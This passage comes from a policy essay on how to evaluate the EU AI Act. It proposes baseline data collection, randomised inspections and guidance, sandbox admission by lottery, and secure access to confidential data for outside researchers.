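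The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) names early warning and accountability among the aims of incident reports. The reports may serve those aims well and still be a poor measure of how often incidents happen, because a reporting duty changes how many incidents people report. To turn the counts into rates, evaluators would also need to know how much each system is used.

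Under the AI Act, makers of AI medical devices have to report only violations of fundamental rights, because medical device law already requires them to report injuries. An evaluator who looked only at reports filed under the AI Act would therefore find hardly any patients harmed by diagnostic software.

Post-market monitoring could show whether products improve, but only if providers measure similar things. One vendor might record how often its hiring tool recommends women while another records only crashes, and an evaluator couldn't combine the two. The 2026 amendment dropped the plan for a mandatory template, and the Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary one. The Commission could put a few common measures in that template, and many providers would probably use them because that is easier than inventing their own.

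Member states must already report fines to the Commission every year, but most enforcement is milder than a fine. Johnson notes that data protection authorities usually don't publish their warnings. The British study of data protection enforcement could include warnings only because its researchers obtained the regulator's logs. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office must publish decisions that find a breach, accept a company's commitments or close a case without finding a breach. It doesn't have to publish its decisions to open an investigation or its requests for information, so outsiders may hear about a case only when it ends.

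### What to collect before the rules apply

Researchers should have plenty of products to compare with the high-risk ones, because the European Commission estimated when it prepared its proposal for the Act that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements. They could use vendors' catalogues and public tenders to select 300 products with uses listed in Annex III and 300 similar products without such uses. They would classify each product by what it does in 2027 and follow all 600. They should record the data every quarter, because a single baseline can't show whether the two groups were already diverging.

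| Measure | Source | Frequency | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, features and documentation of high-risk and unregulated products | Researchers' own sample of products | Quarterly from early 2027 | Baseline and earlier trends |
| Error rates and treatment of different groups | Tests with the same questions or fictional applicants | Twice in 2027, then yearly | Benefits for the people affected |
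| Company number of each provider | EU database and national business registers | At registration, with yearly checks | Linking products to firms' accounts, staff and funding |
| First day on sale in each country, in and outside the EU | Company announcements and ordinary customer accounts | At each launch | Late and withheld products |
| Hours and money spent on each compliance task, by firm size | Survey of the same firms, with some answers checked against invoices | Yearly from 2027 | Added costs, and who bears them |
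| Inspections, warnings, corrections and fines | Authorities' case files | At each step of a case | Strength of enforcement |
| Number of people or decisions affected by each system | Providers' monitoring data | Yearly | Turning incident counts into rates |

A baseline from 2027 is late, since firms have expected the rules for years and some have already changed their products. It can still show what changes when the rules start. Researchers can use archived web pages to extend the data on prices and features back to before 2021. They can't do this for performance. In 2030, nobody will be able to find out how a chatbot answered medical questions in 2027 unless somebody saved its answers or kept a working copy of it.

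The missing company number should be the easiest gap to close. Providers already have to prove their identity when they register, although the documents they need vary between member states. The Commission could let them add their national business register number, and have the database store the date of each entry automatically. With names alone, a researcher would have to guess whether "Nordlys AI" and "Nordlys Analytics ApS" are the same company. Such guesses probably fail most often for start-ups, the firms people worry about most, because they tend to change their names and owners.

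A survey of compliance costs should include a fixed number of firms from each size class. If 95 per cent of providers are small, a random sample of 400 would contain about 20 large ones, which is too few for a reliable comparison. The survey also has to include unregulated firms to show how much spending would have risen without the law.

Authorities should record why they carried out each inspection as well as what they found. An authority that visits only firms with complaints against them will find more breaches than one that visits firms at random. If the reasons aren't recorded, one country's firms may seem to break the law more often than another's only because the two countries choose which firms to inspect in different ways.

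### Letting chance decide who goes first

Authorities can't inspect or advise every firm at once. If they choose at random which firms go first, the firms that wait become a comparison group that differs from the others only by chance. Comparing the groups measures what inspections and guidance add, which matters to anyone dividing a budget between inspections and guidance. It doesn't measure the effect of the Act itself, because the firms that wait are still bound by it.

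Suppose an authority can inspect 200 of 1,000 providers a year. It inspects 150 because of complaints or suspicion and finds breaches at 90 of them. It picks the other 50 at random from the remaining 850 and finds breaches at 10, or 20 per cent. If that rate holds for all 850, about 260 of the 1,000 providers are in breach (90 + 0.20 × 850), or 26 per cent. Without the random sample, the authority would know only the 60 per cent breach rate among the providers it inspected because of complaints or suspicion.

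The draw also lets researchers test whether inspections change behaviour. A year later, they can test products from the 50 inspected firms and from 200 firms that were in the draw but not picked. The testers should be ordinary customers who don't know which firms were inspected. If about 18 per cent of products would fail without an inspection, a study of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more, so several authorities would have to pool their results to detect a smaller one.

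This comparison misses deterrence, because the chance of an inspection may also make the other 200 firms more careful. To measure that, authorities could randomly assign some groups of firms a 5 per cent chance of inspection and others a 20 per cent chance, and tell each firm its real chance.

One precedent from the GDPR is an experiment at a large European telecommunications provider that had to ask its customers for new consent (Godinho de Matos and Adjerid, 2022, *Consumer Consent and Firm Targeting After GDPR*). The experiment randomised when customers received the request, so those still waiting served as the comparison group. Customers who received the request agreed to more uses of their data than before, although they generally kept refusing the more sensitive ones. The company's sales also rose once customers had given these permissions. But the experiment covered one company and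 its existing customers, who may trust it more than they would an unknown website.

An authority could use the same method for personal advice. It could send a checklist to 2,000 small providers in four random batches of 500, three months apart. Suppose that just before the second batch goes out, 40 per cent of the first batch have registered their product, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The checklist then seems to have raised registration by 10 percentage points. A study of this size could reliably detect an effect as small as about 7 points.

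After nine months everyone has the checklist, so the experiment can't measure long-term effects. Firms may also forward it to each other, which would make it look less useful than it is. Authorities can reduce that problem by randomly selecting whole groups, such as all the members of a local business association, but they then need more firms to get the same precision. Official guidelines that interpret the law should still go to everyone at the same time.

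### Testing whether sandboxes work

In a regulatory sandbox, firms test new products under an authority's supervision before they sell them. Each member state must have at least one for AI by 2 August 2027, and the AI Office may set up another for the systems it supervises.

The best-known evidence on sandboxes comes from the one that the UK's financial regulator opened for financial technology in 2016. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised 15 per cent more capital after entering it, relative to firms that did not enter, and that their probability of raising capital rose by 50 per cent.

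These are large effects for a testing programme, and selection may explain part of them. The regulator admitted firms it considered innovative and ready to test, and investors may look for the same qualities. Researchers can compare firms of similar age, size and industry, but they can't observe everything an investor or official notices.

If more suitable firms apply for an AI sandbox than it has room for, a lottery would solve this problem. The authority would reject unsuitable applications and then draw the winners from the rest. The AI Office has to give small and mid-sized companies priority in its own sandbox, so it would hold a separate draw for them. The Act also expects sandboxes to keep up with demand. If a sandbox can admit every suitable firm within a year or so, the draw could decide the order in which they enter.

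A single sandbox is too small for a useful study. Suppose 20 firms win a place by lottery and 20 don't, and 40 per cent of those without a place raise capital within two years. The study could then reliably detect only an increase of about 43 percentage points, and would probably miss a rise from 40 to 60 per cent. Five countries that ran the same lottery and pooled their data could detect that rise, and all 27 could detect an increase of about 8 points. The countries would have to agree on the outcome and the time period before the first firms enter.

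Firms that lose the draw could still get advice. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how authorities can learn from applying the Act, cites research suggesting that innovation hubs could provide many of the benefits of sandboxes. In these hubs, officials answer firms' questions without supervising a test. If firms that get only advice do just as well, authorities could help many more firms for the same money.

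Raising capital is also a strange measure of success for a safety law, because a sandbox might help 20 firms find investors without making their products safer or the rules clearer to other firms. Buscemi and colleagues cite a review of ten years of financial sandboxes that found limited evidence of improvements in the wider regulatory system. Authorities should therefore also test the products that come out of a sandbox. For each legal question that comes up during testing, they could record whether they later published an answer that other firms can use. They also need to keep reports of failed tests so that later readers don't see only the successes.

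### Access for researchers

Outside researchers will need access to confidential data, including incident reports, monitoring data and the accounts of individual firms. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms, but the AI Act gives them no similar general right.

Statistics offices let researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement analyse firms' data on the office's own computers. Staff check every table before releasing it to make sure that nobody can identify a firm from it. The same arrangement could work for data linking products in the EU database to incident reports and company accounts.

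The legal basis for using the data needs attention before data collection starts. Information that the AI Office collects with its new supervisory powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. Evaluating the Act is arguably one of those purposes, but the amendment does not mention outside researchers. Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights, by contrast, can request documentation about AI systems from market surveillance authorities, in machine-readable form, when they need it for their work. An equality body that wants to know whether hiring tools discriminate could request their documentation and commission researchers to test them.

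Authorities should not decide alone who gets access, because some of the research will evaluate their work. New York's agency, for instance, declined to look into why it received so few complaints. An independent panel could approve projects, and authorities could check results for confidential information without being able to block unwelcome findings.

### Objections

When an authority can't serve every firm, a lottery gives similar firms the same chance. Choosing by date of application favours firms with good lawyers, and leaving the choice to officials makes favouritism possible. A firm that loses the draw may still complain of unequal treatment, and the complaint would be justified if the authority held back help that it could easily give to everyone, or ignored a dangerous product to preserve a comparison group. Urgent cases should therefore never be part of the draw.

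Random inspections leave fewer inspections for suspected firms. In the example above, inspectors found breaches at 60 per cent of suspected firms and at 20 per cent of randomly chosen ones. If the authority had another 50 equally suspicious firms to visit, inspecting 50 random firms instead would mean finding about 20 fewer breaches a year. That is a serious loss, and a small authority may reasonably choose to do fewer random inspections. But an authority that does none can't tell how many breaches it misses, or whether its suspicions are any better than chance.

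Firms also object to more paperwork, which the 2026 amendment was meant to reduce. Collecting most of the missing data would add little paperwork. Researchers can collect prices and launch dates themselves, and a database can record the date of each entry automatically. A cost survey would take up firms' time. If 500 providers each spend four hours on it at €50 an hour, it costs them €100,000 a year, or 0.1 per cent of the lowest figure in the Commission's 2021 forecast of total compliance costs. Detailed monitoring data would cost far more to provide, so evaluators should request them from only a sample of firms.

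Confidentiality is the hardest objection to answer. A company that expects its incidents to become public may report fewer of them, which would harm both supervision and research. Secure access and delayed publication reduce this risk where there are many firms. They work less well for frontier models, because if a published total covers only two developers, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With so few developers, authorities may have to let researchers see the data but allow them to publish only broad conclusions, which other researchers could check under the same conditions.
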